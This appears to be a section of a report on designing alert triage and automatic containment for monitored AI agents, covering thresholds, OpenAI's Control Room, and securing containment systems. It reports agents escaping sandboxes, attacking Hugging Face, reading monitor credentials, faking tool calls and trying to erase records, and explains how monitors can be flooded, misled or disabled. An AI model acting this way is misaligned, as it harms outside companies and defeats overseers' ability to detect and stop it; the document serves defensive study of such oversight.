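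Two experiments measured people's performance. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), Microsoft tested its own AI agent with analysts who were judging suspicious emails reported by users. With the agent's help, analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails in the same time, mainly because it put the dangerous ones first and dealt quickly with the rest. Compared with unaided analysts, they checked emails the agent called malicious just as carefully, but they took less care over those it called harmless and agreed with it much more often.

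The paper concludes that there is little benefit in showing analysts the emails the agent considers harmless. Hiding those emails would save time, but it would also remove the last chance to catch the agent's mistakes. The finding better supports hiding the agent's verdict than hiding the email. If analysts regularly judge a random sample of dismissed emails without knowing the verdict, the team can learn what the agent misses.

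The other experiment, *ContextBuddy* (2025), tested an assistant that directs analysts to the relevant features of an alert. One round of guidance raised their accuracy from 65.4% to 86.5% and cut the average time per alert from 187 to 142 seconds. Several rounds of guidance did not improve accuracy. The study was small, apparently with 13 people in each condition, but it suggests that pointing analysts to the relevant evidence can make them both faster and more accurate.

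A more cautious design leaves the verdict to the analyst. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI companion, used in a working SOC, that collects evidence from several systems and drafts the report. Gathering this evidence by hand was repetitive, but the decision depended on knowledge of the organisation. In AI monitoring, a similar tool could collect the user's instructions, the transcript and the network logs before the responder opens the case.

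### A new problem inside an old incident

Suppose a responder has found the fault behind the 601 alerts about the package server and is waiting for engineers to fix it. Another agent then starts copying credentials from the same server. The software adds the new alert to the open incident because it involves the same server. The count rises from 601 to 602, and nobody looks at the new alert.

The main countermeasure to this over-merging is to raise an incident's severity when a new kind of behaviour appears. Results from Uetz and colleagues give this some support, because the number of different rules triggered predicted attacks better than the number of alerts. But their measure would miss new behaviour that triggers a rule that has already fired. For AI agents, it is safer to define a kind of behaviour by its action and target as well as the rule it triggers.

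The second safeguard is to send a new notice when the incident's scope grows. These notices take up some attention, because a spreading attack could produce one every minute. Combining the notices from a few minutes into one reduces the interruptions, provided the first goes out at once.

Reading a random sample of an incident's alerts is a useful check on both rules, but a poor way to find one hidden alert. A responder who reads 20 of the 602 alerts has about a 3% chance of seeing the one about credentials. If a bad grouping key had filled a tenth of the incident with alerts that didn't belong there, the same sample would include at least one of them 88% of the time. To find a single odd alert, the responder should read at least one alert of each kind.

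### A pattern split across small incidents

Under-merging hides a problem by making each part look minor. For example, grouping by run splits three attempts to read the same scoring file, each in a different run, into three incidents. If responders read a random tenth of such incidents, they have a 27% chance of reading at least one of the three, but only a 0.1% chance of reading all three.

Risk scores can help here if the software also adds them up by file, credential or task over several weeks, including scores from alerts in closed incidents. The company can also examine the links its software rejected, as Microsoft's researchers do, to find rules or gaps in threat intelligence that kept related alerts apart.

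Both remedies require the company to keep every raw event. If the software keeps only a count and the latest example from a group of repeats, nobody can regroup the events if someone later finds a better grouping key. The incident can display a single line with a count, as long as every original record stays available. Older records can move to cheaper, slower storage.

### Silence after a harmless verdict

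When a responder closes an incident as harmless, the software may also suppress later alerts that look the same. This works well until the circumstances change. For example, a responder may close an incident in which an agent read a credentials file at its user's request. If the agent reads the same file next month for a different user who didn't ask it to, the software may suppress that alert too.

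Every suppression should therefore have an expiry date, which adds little work. Suppose a suppression silences ten alerts a day that would each take ten minutes to review, saving about 608 hours a year. If it expires every month and a responder spends ten minutes deciding whether to renew it, those decisions take two hours a year. The suppression should also end early if the agent's instructions, permissions or model change, because the original verdict was based on the old ones.

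An AI model's verdict should not suppress later alerts, at least until the company has measured how often the model dismisses real attacks. The model in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* closed at least a third of the alerts that showed an attack. If each closure had also silenced later alerts, people would have had fewer chances to notice an attack that continued. The software should keep recording suppressed alerts and include them in the random reviews.

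### A real attack behind a flood of noise

A large burst of alerts can draw attention away from an attack elsewhere. An attacker may cause the burst on purpose, but with AI agents an ordinary fault can have the same effect. Uetz and colleagues acknowledge the danger but argue that it doesn't count against risk-based alerting, because a deliberate distraction works equally well without it.

Ranking alerts, by severity or anything else, can make a flood of noise more effective at hiding a real alert. Suppose there are 1,000 noise alerts and one real alert, and analysts have time to read 100. If they pick at random, they have about a 10% chance of reading the real one. If they instead read from the top of a ranking that puts all the noise above the real alert, they will miss it.

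Grouping is a good defence because it can turn the 1,000 noise alerts into one incident and leave the real alert second in the queue. It fails if the software merges the real alert into the flood, so the rules for new behaviour and growing scope matter most during a flood. The team can also limit how much of the queue any one source may fill, and spend a fixed share of its time on randomly chosen incidents below the point where it usually stops reading. A sudden jump in alert volume should itself raise an alert. The storage for raw events needs enough spare room that a flood can't push out records of other events from the same period.

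## Deciding which containment runs without waiting for a person

Even when alerts are well grouped and ranked, an agent can keep working while the responder reads them or sleeps. After its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI called for safeguards that operate at the speed of the agents. An automatic pause can act that quickly, but it will sometimes stop good work. A designer therefore has to decide, for each kind of alert, whether containment may run before a person reviews the alert.

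### Four arrangements

Suppose a monitor flags an agent at 03:00 for copying credentials from a package server. If a person must approve containment, the monitor pages the responder and the agent carries on until the responder orders a stop. With a timeout, the system stops the agent if nobody has answered by a deadline. If the system contains first, it stops the agent at once and a person reviews the stop afterwards. The company can also have the system stop the agent, log the reason, and notify nobody.

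| Arrangement | If the responder is asleep | If the responder is overloaded | If the responder is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person must approve | The agent works until someone wakes up | The agent works while the alert waits in the queue | A wrong dismissal leaves the agent running |
| The system acts after a timeout | The agent works until the deadline | The system ends up deciding many of the cases, late | A wrong dismissal cancels the stop |
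| Contain first | The agent stays stopped, even if it did nothing wrong | Stopped work piles up, and responders may release it in bulk | A wrong release restarts a harmful agent |
| Contain and only log | No difference | No difference | Nobody reviews the stop, so nobody corrects the monitor's mistakes either |

Requiring approval for containment is fail-open, because the agent continues if nobody answers. Permission prompts in coding tools are fail-closed, because the agent waits for an answer before acting. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes a mode of its coding tool Codex in which a second model checks each tool call that needs elevated permissions, then either blocks it or asks the user. This check works less well against a series of steps that each look acceptable.

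A timeout works only if everyone knows what counts as an answer. In the September case of the model that reached the internet through DNS queries, a reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run continued. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that it "did not stop automatically as expected". Staff were then unsure whether they should have stopped it, and someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. Whatever caused the failure, an acknowledgement shows only that a person has seen the alert, so the timeout should keep running until someone decides to contain or release the agent.

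Overload also changes the effect of a timeout. With ten-minute reviews and one responder at 80% load, the queueing model used earlier implies that 55% of alerts have no verdict after 30 minutes. If the system stops agents that have no verdict by a 30-minute deadline, it would still stop more than half of the flagged agents, but half an hour after the alert.

Waiting for a person is still worthwhile when a stop is expensive and harm builds slowly. Suppose stopping a large training run costs $200,000, the harm from a real problem grows by $1,000 a minute, and one alert in ten is true. Giving responders ten minutes before an automatic stop adds $1,000 of expected harm per alert. If they clear half of the false alerts in that time, the delay saves an average of $90,000 per alert by avoiding unnecessary stops. The same delay would be much riskier with an agent copying a model's weights to an outside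 server, which could do all of its damage in ten minutes.

OpenAI's session monitor for its long-running model contains first, pausing the session before asking the user. OpenAI made the initial version deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt less. When the company replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved, it reported that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only low-severity cases. One missed command would have killed every process the model had permission to end on its machine if the command had not timed out. A containment rule should be based on the harm such a command could have done, because a similar command may not time out.

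The user usually knows best what the agent was supposed to do, but also wants the task finished. Letting the user decide whether to resume a session seems acceptable after a minor overstep, but after an attempt to leave the sandbox, someone without a stake in the task should decide.

Anthropic's auto mode for its coding agent comes close to containing actions and only logging them, because it notifies the user about blocked actions only when they accumulate. Blocking one action does little harm when there is another way to do the job. But a bad rule can block legitimate work for months, so someone should still read a random sample of the log.

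### Separate thresholds for containing and paging

Let *p* be the probability that an alert is true, *C* the cost of a needless stop, and *H* the harm the company avoids by stopping the agent at once instead of waiting for a person. An immediate stop gains *H* with probability *p* and loses *C* with probability 1 − *p*. It is worthwhile when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

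*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

With invented values of $2,000 for *C* and $500,000 for *H*, the threshold is 2,000 / 502,000, or about 0.4%.

A page uses up the responder's attention whether the alert is true or false. If that attention is worth *A* and the page brings a benefit *V* when the alert is true, paging is worthwhile when

*p* > *A* / *V*

If a page costs $300 of attention and is worth $10,000 when the alert is true, this threshold is 3%.

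| Probability that the alert is true | Containment | Human attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.4% | None | Log, with a random sample for review |
| 0.4% to 3% | At once | Review in batches |
| Above 3% | At once | Page |

A single threshold for both containment and paging would be expensive wherever the company set it. At 0.4%, a page would cost $300 and bring an average benefit of $40. At 3%, the system would not contain an alert with a 2% chance of being true, which would save an expected $1,960 in stopping costs but allow an expected $10,000 of harm.

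The page is worth only $10,000, far less than *H*, because containment has already prevented most of the harm. The responder still has to look for damage already done and for other agents involved. Without automatic containment, a page would be worth much more. If a prompt responder could prevent half of the $500,000, the paging threshold would fall to 0.12%, and the company would have to page people for far weaker alerts. Automatic containment can therefore reduce alert fatigue as well as harm.

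The invented company from earlier has a monitor that raised about 1,000 false alerts and 0.9 true ones a day, a precision of 0.09%. Stopping every flagged run would cost about $2 million a day and avoid $450,000 of harm. After the company cuts false positives tenfold, an average alert has about a 0.9% chance of being true, and stopping every flagged run would cost $200,000 a day and still avoid $450,000 of harm. Paging someone for every alert would cost about $30,000 a day for a benefit of $9,000, so the alerts are better reviewed in a batch, which would take two people one shift each.

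At exactly 0.4%, the company makes about 250 needless stops for each true one, and their combined cost of $500,000 equals the harm avoided. Alerts above the threshold do better, with 49 needless stops for each true one at 2%. The formula leaves out the pressure to turn the monitor off that will come from people whose work keeps stopping for no reason. That pressure is a good reason to make pauses short and cheap before relying on such a low threshold.

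The calculation also assumes that *p* is a real probability, which a monitor's raw score usually is not. To estimate *p*, a team has to review past alerts with similar scores and count the true ones. If four of 1,000 are true, the best estimate is 0.4%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 1%. *H* is even harder to estimate because it depends on what an agent would have done next. If *H* were $50,000 instead of $500,000, the containment threshold would rise to 3.8%, above the paging threshold. Some alerts would then justify a page but not an automatic stop. A page in that range would be worth more than $10,000 because the agent would still be running, so the paging threshold would fall further.

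A more awkward assumption is that a needless stop costs the same whether or not anyone is paged. Much of that cost may come from the run sitting idle until someone reviews it. If paging someone about a false alert would get the run restarted early enough to save more than $300, the page would be worthwhile, and the middle row of the table would no longer apply. A company can keep idle time from costing that much by reviewing batches every hour or two instead of once a day, or by giving a paused run's computing capacity to other work. The formula also adds up the costs of separate stops, although pausing 2,000 copies of an agent at once may do more damage than pausing them at different times.

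### Why containment should act on raw events

Grouping alerts reduces the number of interruptions, but its delays and mistakes also affect any containment that depends on it. Notification timers and periodic grouping can each add seconds or minutes, during which an agent can do a great deal, and a severity rating based on the whole incident may take even longer to rise.

A wrongly merged alert is a greater danger. In the earlier example, an alert about an agent copying credentials was merged into an open incident, so nobody read it. If containment started only when an incident opened, that agent would also have kept running. If each alert were checked against the containment rules before grouping, the agent would be stopped even though nobody was notified.

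The events should therefore take two separate routes. Containment rules on the first route examine each ungrouped event or monitor verdict as it arrives, including verdicts on long sequences of actions. Software on the second route groups alerts and decides whom to notify and when. The containment route will receive many duplicates, which must be harmless. Pausing a run that is already paused should do nothing, and a late duplicate should not pause the run again after a responder has released it.

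If a responder releases an agent that had permission to read a credentials file, the rule that paused it may pause it again a minute later when it rereads the file. The release should therefore exempt reads of that file for the rest of that run. A broader exemption would let other agents read the file without permission.

Incidents still help decide how far containment should extend. The event that triggers containment identifies one agent, while the incident shows which other agents belong to the same run or use the same credential. Suppose one copy in an evaluation with 200 copies attacks the package server. If the alert is false, pausing that copy costs $2,000 and pausing all 200 costs $400,000. If the wider pause would avoid $500,000 of further harm, it is justified only when the probability that the other copies are also dangerous is at least 44%. One copy's behaviour may not be enough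 evidence of that, but the same attempt by ten copies probably is.

When containment extends to related activity, it should follow strong links, such as a shared run identifier or credential, rather than weak ones, such as similar behaviour. An attacker may be able to create a weak link to stop someone else's work.

### From pausing to deletion

Each action has its own threshold because some actions are much harder to reverse than others. The costs in the table are invented, and each threshold assumes that the action alone would avoid $500,000 of harm.

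| Action | What it takes to reverse it | Cost if needless | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause a run and save its state | Resume it | $2,000 | 0.4% |
| Cut a run's network access | Reconnect it and repeat failed transfers | $3,000 | 0.6% |
| Revoke one run's credential | Issue a new one and restart its connections | $5,000 | 1% |
| Revoke a shared credential | Issue new ones to everyone who used it | $50,000 | 9% |
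| End a process without saved state | Repeat the lost work | $100,000 | 17% |
| Delete files, a machine or a model checkpoint | Restore a backup, if there is one | $500,000 | 50% |

A company can take more than one of these actions. If a pause has already prevented most of the harm, *H* for the next action is only the harm that remains. Suppose revoking a shared credential after the pause would avoid another $50,000 in harm. The threshold for revoking it then rises from 9% to 50%, because the company would be risking $50,000 to avoid losing the same amount. It therefore makes sense for the system to pause the run automatically and leave the credential to a person, unless there are signs that another agent or an outsider has copied it.

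Even a pause has side effects. An agent paused halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. A system can reduce this risk by letting agents mark the beginning and end of such operations, and delaying the pause until a marked operation ends. The delay needs a short limit, because otherwise an agent could avoid containment by marking everything it does. A pause also does not necessarily stop programs that the agent has already started, so it helps to cut network access at the same time.

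A stop is reversible only if the system has saved what it needs to resume. According to an OpenAI help page, users cannot resume some chats that OpenAI ended as a precaution, for example on mobile devices or when the customer has opted out of data retention. OpenAI advises these users to check that the agent's work so far looks safe. Ending a chat that cannot be resumed should require stronger evidence than pausing one that can.

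Deletion is a poor automatic response at any threshold because it destroys evidence. Isolating the affected system usually gives the same protection. When OpenAI found in early July 2026 that agents had taken over a package server, staff took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials, according to the technical report.

### Industrial safety trips

Refineries and chemical plants separated alerting from containment long before there were AI agents to monitor. Operators respond to alarms, but a safety trip runs automatically. If the level in a tank rises too high, for example, a sensor signals a logic unit, which closes the inlet valve. Engineers normally keep this equipment separate from the ordinary control system so that one fault cannot disable both. They often choose valves that move to the safe position when power fails. After a trip, someone has to find the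 cause before restarting the plant.

These trips follow the advice given after the Milford Haven explosion that a plant's safety should not depend on an operator. An operator who is getting too many alarms may miss the one about the tank, but the valve will still close if the trip works.

Plants typically set the alarm to sound before the trip. A tank might sound an alarm at 80% full and trip at 95%, which gives the operator time to correct the level without a shutdown. In the AI example, containment has the lower threshold. The order differs mainly because shutting down a refinery unit is expensive and restarting it can be dangerous, while a paused agent can often resume within seconds. If a training run is very expensive to stop, the industrial order may suit an AI developer better.

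Engineers often limit needless trips by installing three sensors and acting only when at least two agree. Suppose each sensor independently raises a false signal 1% of the time and misses a real danger 10% of the time. Requiring two to agree reduces false trips to 0.03% and misses to 2.8%. AI monitors that read the same transcript will gain less from voting because they are less independent than a transcript monitor, a network log and an identity log.

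A trip also relies on a simple measurement, such as the level in a tank, and does not have to work out why the tank is filling. A monitor often has to judge what an agent intends or what a user allowed. For AI agents, the closest equivalent to a trip is a rule on a boundary that nothing should cross, such as a connection to the public internet from a sandbox that should have none. A containment rule should react to the crossing itself. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian report on the September case, describes alerts that OpenAI's system misinterpreted. When an agent had not obtained the information it wanted, the system sometimes took this as a sign that the attempt to get out had failed, although requests had already reached outside services.

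### How OpenAI's rules have changed

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the company's paging rule. When the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it raises a highest-priority alert and pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

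This rule puts the burden of proof on continuing, which fits the threshold calculation. With the invented values, a responder should release a run only when the probability of harm has fallen below 0.4%, so a run that is probably fine should stay paused. But the rule still depended on people to pause the run, so nothing would stop the agent if all three teams slept through the page. In the technical report later that month, OpenAI described infrastructure to terminate evaluations when paged staff do not respond, but the company was still building it.

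The 30 minutes also did not begin with the agent's action. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flagged the activity. If the company used both 30-minute periods in full, an agent could run for an hour after the system flagged its activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing as the model use it monitored, with large differences between workloads. This estimate excludes delayed experiments and the responders' time.

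The September run showed the weakness of relying on people to stop a run. The monitors and the reviewer were quick, but the run continued for more than two hours. Mediafax reports that OpenAI then revised its procedures for intervening. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the company also paused training its most advanced models for 11 days, resuming on 1 October.

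In November, OpenAI announced a central system that tracks research jobs and can stop them. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives a maximum of 35 seconds between a decision to intervene and the end of model output. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. Each research job that uses agents must have an approved safety case, a documented argument that the job is safe enough to run. When the job starts, it gets an identifier from Control Room.
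2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The inference engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission to continue.
4. To stop the job, a monitoring system sends Control Room a termination request with the identifier. The inference engine then refuses the job's later requests.

The 35 seconds come from a cache of recent permissions, which saves the engine from looking up every request. OpenAI enforces the stop at the inference engine because all model output passes through a few uniform systems, whereas research code is scattered and changes often. The stop therefore does not depend on the research code. Control Room is also fail-closed, meaning that if it breaks down, the engines refuse all requests that depend on it. According to *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a report on the Chinese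 news site 凤凰网, this already covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to others.

According to the same report, the monitor can either raise an alert or pause a job directly, depending on how severe the risk is. For at least some alerts, this moves OpenAI from requiring a person's decision towards containing first. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no figures on how often Control Room stops jobs or how many of those stops follow false alarms. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the company's threshold is near break-even.

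CIOL also points out that the research process may keep running after it loses access to the model. A stopped agent can no longer plan its next step, but a script it started earlier could presumably go on copying files. Control Room is therefore a strong way to pause the model, but it does not replace cutting network access.

Detection can take much longer than the stop. For frontier training runs and internal coding agents, an AI reviewer checks the activity when a turn ends and when the agent summarises its earlier work to save space. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. Reducing the 35 seconds to zero, as OpenAI intends, would make little difference if an agent had already run unchecked for half an hour. It would matter more when a network rule detects a forbidden connection at once. In the September case, detection took about 15 minutes,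 so an automatic stop through Control Room could have ended the run's access to the model within about 16 minutes.

OpenAI also separates alerts from containment for outside customers. According to its developer documentation, its misalignment monitoring can block a conversation only when the request uses one of several methods that let the system recognise later requests as part of the same conversation. Other requests through the same interface can still trigger alerts, which a customer can receive through a webhook, an automatic message to the customer's own software. Setting up the webhook does not turn on automatic stopping, so a customer who wants containment for those requests has to build it, for example by having their software pause the agent when the message arrives.

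### The case for human approval

A person may have information that the monitor lacks. Suppose a company asks an agent to attack one of its own servers as a test. A monitor may correctly identify the attack but have no record of the authorisation. Automatic containment would repeatedly interrupt this kind of work.

The monitor can receive some of that context before the work begins. If the approved plan for the test lists the servers the agent may attack, the monitor can ignore attacks on those servers and stop the agent when it attacks anything else. The safety cases OpenAI requires could include such limits. People still have to judge what nobody anticipated, although context can mislead them too. According to the technical report, on-call staff at OpenAI traced suspicious network activity to a cybersecurity evaluation in June 2026 and advised that stopping it was unnecessary.

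Accountability is another reason to involve a person. When a responder orders a stop, others can ask that person for reasons and appeal the decision. After an automatic stop, the people who built the monitor may blame the people who set the threshold, and the person whose work was lost may get no useful answer from either. This is a good reason to give every containment rule a named owner who must review its stops and can change the rule. The case for making the owner approve each stop at 03:00 is weaker, because a tired person who approves everything adds little accountability.

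Stopping good work is also disruptive, as OpenAI's pauses show. Besides the 11-day pause in the autumn, the company paused reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment for two weeks over the summer. People decided on both pauses, and both covered far more than one run, so they are poor evidence of how disruptive a brief automatic pause would be. They do show why a person should decide on such a wide stop.

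Human approval is therefore most justified when a stop would disrupt a lot of work or be hard to undo, such as ending a long training run or revoking a credential that hundreds of agents share. The system can still pause the suspect agent first and then ask a responder about the larger step. While the agent is paused, the responder can read the transcript and talk to the owner of the work.

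## Security risks of automatic containment

A system that can stop agents without human approval can stop the wrong ones. Anyone who takes control of the system, or can trigger it, can deliberately halt work. Safeguards exist for each of these problems, but they take time or effort, and some weaken containment.

### False triggers as an attack

Suppose a company's AI customer-service agent reads incoming emails, and a monitor pauses the whole service when it detects signs of tampering. An outsider who can produce those signs can make the service unavailable, which is called a denial-of-service attack. The attacker needs no access to the company's systems, because the company's own containment pauses the service.

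The main safeguard is to limit each automatic stop to what the person who triggered it already controls. If a suspicious email pauses only the conversation it belongs to, the sender can't use it to shut down anyone else's. But a real attack through 50 accounts then requires 50 separate stops, unless a responder notices the pattern and orders a wider one.

It also helps to base containment on what an agent does instead of what it reads. In Anthropic's auto mode, one program scans the web pages, files and other material the agent reads. If it finds what looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, it adds a warning and lets the agent continue. A separate classifier can block actions, but it receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so an outsider's text can cause a block only by changing what the agent does. The drawback is that the classifier has less context. If the agent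 tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it made up.

False triggers also weaken the case for containing early, which depends on the share of alerts that are true. Suppose 20 of a rule's last 1,000 stops were justified. That is 2%, well above the 0.4% break-even point in the earlier example. If an attacker adds 9,000 false stops, the share falls to 0.2% and the rule does more harm than good. Switching it off would restore service but also remove the protection, which may be what the attacker wanted. Making each stop less disruptive is safer. In Anthropic's system, where a blocked agent can try another way, a false block usually leads to just one retry.

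### When one faulty rule stops everything

A company can cause the same kind of outage by accident. Antivirus software is an old form of automatic containment. It quarantines suspicious files by moving them where no program can run them, without waiting for a person. The antivirus company McAfee released virus definition update 5958 on 21 April 2010, at 6 a.m. Pacific time according to its statement, reproduced by Krebs on Security (2010).

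McAfee's DAT 5958 update wrongly identified svchost.exe, a file that Windows needs for basic services such as networking, as a virus called W32/Wecorl.a. On computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3, McAfee's software blocked or quarantined the file, and many of the computers then restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection. US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), a notice from the US government's computer emergency team, lists a "denial-of-service condition" among the symptoms, although there had been no attack.

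Bruneau (2010), in *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, collected about a hundred reports, by his estimate, for the Internet Storm Center, which gathers warnings from security staff. Some described networks with thousands of machines down, and some came from organisations that had closed for business until they could fix the problem. At one reader's company, almost all 600 users in the head office and call centres lost the use of their computers. These reports show how badly the update affected some organisations, but not how many machines it affected in total.

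The tool that companies used to manage McAfee's software made the failure spread faster because it delivered the update across whole networks. It could not repair the affected machines because they had lost the network connection it relied on. But some administrators used it to stop the update from reaching more computers.

According to Tom's Hardware's *McAfee Update is Shutting Down Windows XP PCs*, McAfee withdrew the update and issued a small corrective file, followed by new definitions. In *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file*, Microsoft told users to install the corrective file before restoring svchost.exe from quarantine, presumably because the software would otherwise have quarantined it again. Staff generally had to do this at each machine. One of Bruneau's readers repaired some computers remotely with a startup script, but this worked only where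 svchost.exe was still in place.

Another reader reported good results from updating a test group of machines before the rest. A company can introduce a containment rule the same way, first having it only log what it would have stopped, then applying it to a few agents, and then to all of them. This delays protection against new threats. Even an hour's test would probably have caught the McAfee fault because it appeared so quickly, but a week's test could miss a rule that misfires only on a monthly job.

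Testing won't catch every fault, so each rule also needs a limit on how much it may stop without a person's approval. Suppose a faulty rule matches all 2,000 of a company's agents and each needless pause costs $2,000, as before. Pausing them all would cost $4 million, but a limit of 20 pauses without approval would reduce the loss to $40,000.

The limit becomes a weakness when many agents really are misbehaving. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. A limit of 20 would have left 680 attackers running until someone raised it. The system should therefore page a responder as soon as it reaches the limit.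 Until the responder decides, it can block the flagged kind of action for the remaining agents and let them continue with everything else. A rule that detects a forbidden network connection can have a higher limit than one that judges an agent's intentions, because it has fewer ways to be wrong about every agent at once.

The McAfee case shows that responders must also be able to undo a stop without relying on anything the containment has taken away. If a stop cuts a machine off from the network, for example, they need another way to send the command that reconnects it.

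### Protecting the containment system

Containment software needs permission to pause runs, revoke credentials and cut connections across a company, so its own credentials are valuable to an attacker. An attack on the medical technology company Stryker in March 2026 shows how much damage attackers can do with tools that have such broad access. *Attack on Stryker's Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the attackers remotely erased tens of thousands of employee devices. Companies normally use remote wiping for protection, for instance to stop a thief from reading a stolen laptop. Bloomberg's *Cyberattack Hits Stryker; Pro-Iran Group Claims Credit* (2026) describes the company's global operations as crippled, with many employees sent home.

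A week after the attack, CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, advised organisations to give each administrative role only the permissions it needs and to require sign-in methods that resist phishing. It also advised them to require a second administrator's approval for drastic actions such as wiping devices.

An AI developer can apply the first piece of advice by dividing the containment system into parts with separate permissions. The program that pauses runs doesn't need permission to delete anything, read the agents' data or issue credentials. Releasing a run should take a different credential from pausing it. Someone who steals the pausing credential could still try to pause everything, so the system that carries out the pauses, which the thief doesn't control, should enforce the limit on each rule. This division gives the company more services to maintain and responders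 more to remember in an emergency. A second approval makes sense for deletion but not for pauses, since the run would continue while the company waited for another administrator at 03:00.

The attacker may also be one of the monitored agents. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, agents read 956 secrets on 19 July from a cloud-hosted secrets manager, which stores passwords, keys and other credentials. The secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool. The report's timeline records no use of those credentials against the tool. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that developers should assume models may attack the control environment, and that preventing, detecting and limiting harm each require several overlapping, independent controls.

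Controls can easily lose their independence, for example by sharing a credential store. Suppose three controls each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in 1,000. If the controls keep their credentials in the same store, and an agent breaks into it one time in 20, all three fail together at least 50 times as often. Separate storage and separate administrators reduce this risk but make the controls more expensive to run.

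An agent can disable a monitor without meaning to. OpenAI explains that the model's file searches were stuck and its other commands were hanging when it wrote the command that would have ended every process it had permission to end. The model was apparently trying to clear the machine. The command would also have ended any monitor running on that machine under the same account.

The system that stops the agent should therefore run on other machines, under an account the agent can't use, and block something the agent needs but can't replace, such as the network gateway or access to the model. OpenAI's Control Room does this by stopping runs at the inference engine. But a system outside the agent's environment has less information about what is happening inside it, so it is more likely to stop the agent at a bad moment.

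If the monitor is an AI model, an agent can also try to influence it through the text the monitor reads. Anthropic removes the agent's messages from the classifier's input so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. In Anthropic's tests, adding those messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's wishes. The classifier missed the fewest of these actions when it saw only tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Anthropic's chosen setup can't detect bad intentions that appear only in the agent's reasoning, so detecting them requires a separate monitor.

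### Evidence and unfinished work

Ending a process erases whatever it held in memory. Resetting a container, the isolated environment in which an agent works, can also erase recent records. Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined were missing small parts, apparently in part because of container resets. Some agents deliberately tried to cause a reset, which would have removed their recent activity from the transcript. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that any of these agents had succeeded by 13 July. A containment rule that resets containers would destroy this evidence without the agent having to cause the reset itself.

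Before terminating an agent, the system should pause it, cut its network access and save a snapshot of its memory, disk and open connections. Saving 200 gigabytes at one gigabyte a second takes a little over three minutes, which does little harm while the agent is isolated. Snapshots of that size for 2,000 agents would take 400 terabytes of storage. A company might take full snapshots of a few agents and keep only the logs and changed files of the others, though it might choose the wrong ones. Snapshots can also contain stolen credentials, so few people should have access to them.

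Agents had left publicly accessible files in an account on another company's storage platform. On 20 July, OpenAI preserved the files before removing them, and responders found Hugging Face credentials among them. When they contacted Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of those credentials after a break-in to its own systems, as the technical report describes. This helped both companies recognise that they were probably investigating the same incident. Deleting the files immediately might have ended the exposure slightly sooner, but it would have destroyed the evidence that connected the two investigations.

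Logs are useful as evidence only if agents can't change them. In the same report, OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Yet Wijk and colleagues found faked tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they evaluated, though the faked calls were all small and obvious tests. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless they concern different records. In any case, a designer should use a system outside the agent's container to record commands and connections as they happen, and compare that record with the transcript.

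A sudden stop can also leave work half done, and the best way to avoid this is to stop as little as possible. Anthropic's system blocks the individual action and lets the session continue. If it ended the session each time its classifier wrongly blocked a call, up to a third of harmless sessions with 100 calls would end early, by the earlier estimate, and the share would be higher for longer sessions. After repeated blocks, the system normally brings in the user. If the agent is running unattended, the system ends the process instead, so unattended runs need to save their state as they go.

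### Why a notice should follow every stop

A successful block can hide a continuing problem. On 9 July 2026, one of OpenAI's agents gained full control of the machine that hosted its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's network controls refused the connection, but according to the technical report, the agent then bypassed them through the package server. The refused connection was a warning that an agent was already outside its sandbox and looking for a way out.

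Every automatic stop should produce a notice to the owner of the work and to the team responsible for the rule. At one million tool calls a day, a false-positive rate of 0.4% would produce about 4,000 false blocks, and sending a separate notice for each would bring back alert fatigue. Most notices should instead go in a daily list grouped by rule and target, which might have only a few dozen lines. The system should page someone if attempts on the same target continue after a block, whether they come from the same agent or from others. A counter that resets every session can't detect attempts spread across several sessions, so the company also needs a running total for each target.

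The system that carries out an automatic stop should also send the notice telling people about it. If the monitor sent the notice, an attacker who took over the monitor could stop work and withhold the notice.

### When the monitor breaks

A monitor can crash, lose its connection or return an answer that other software can't read. The blogger finisky writes in *Inside Claude Code's YOLO Classifier* that Anthropic's coding agent fails closed, meaning that it blocks the action if the classifier fails or takes too long. If this happens often, users go back to approving actions by hand, which is a weak fallback because they approve nearly all such requests.

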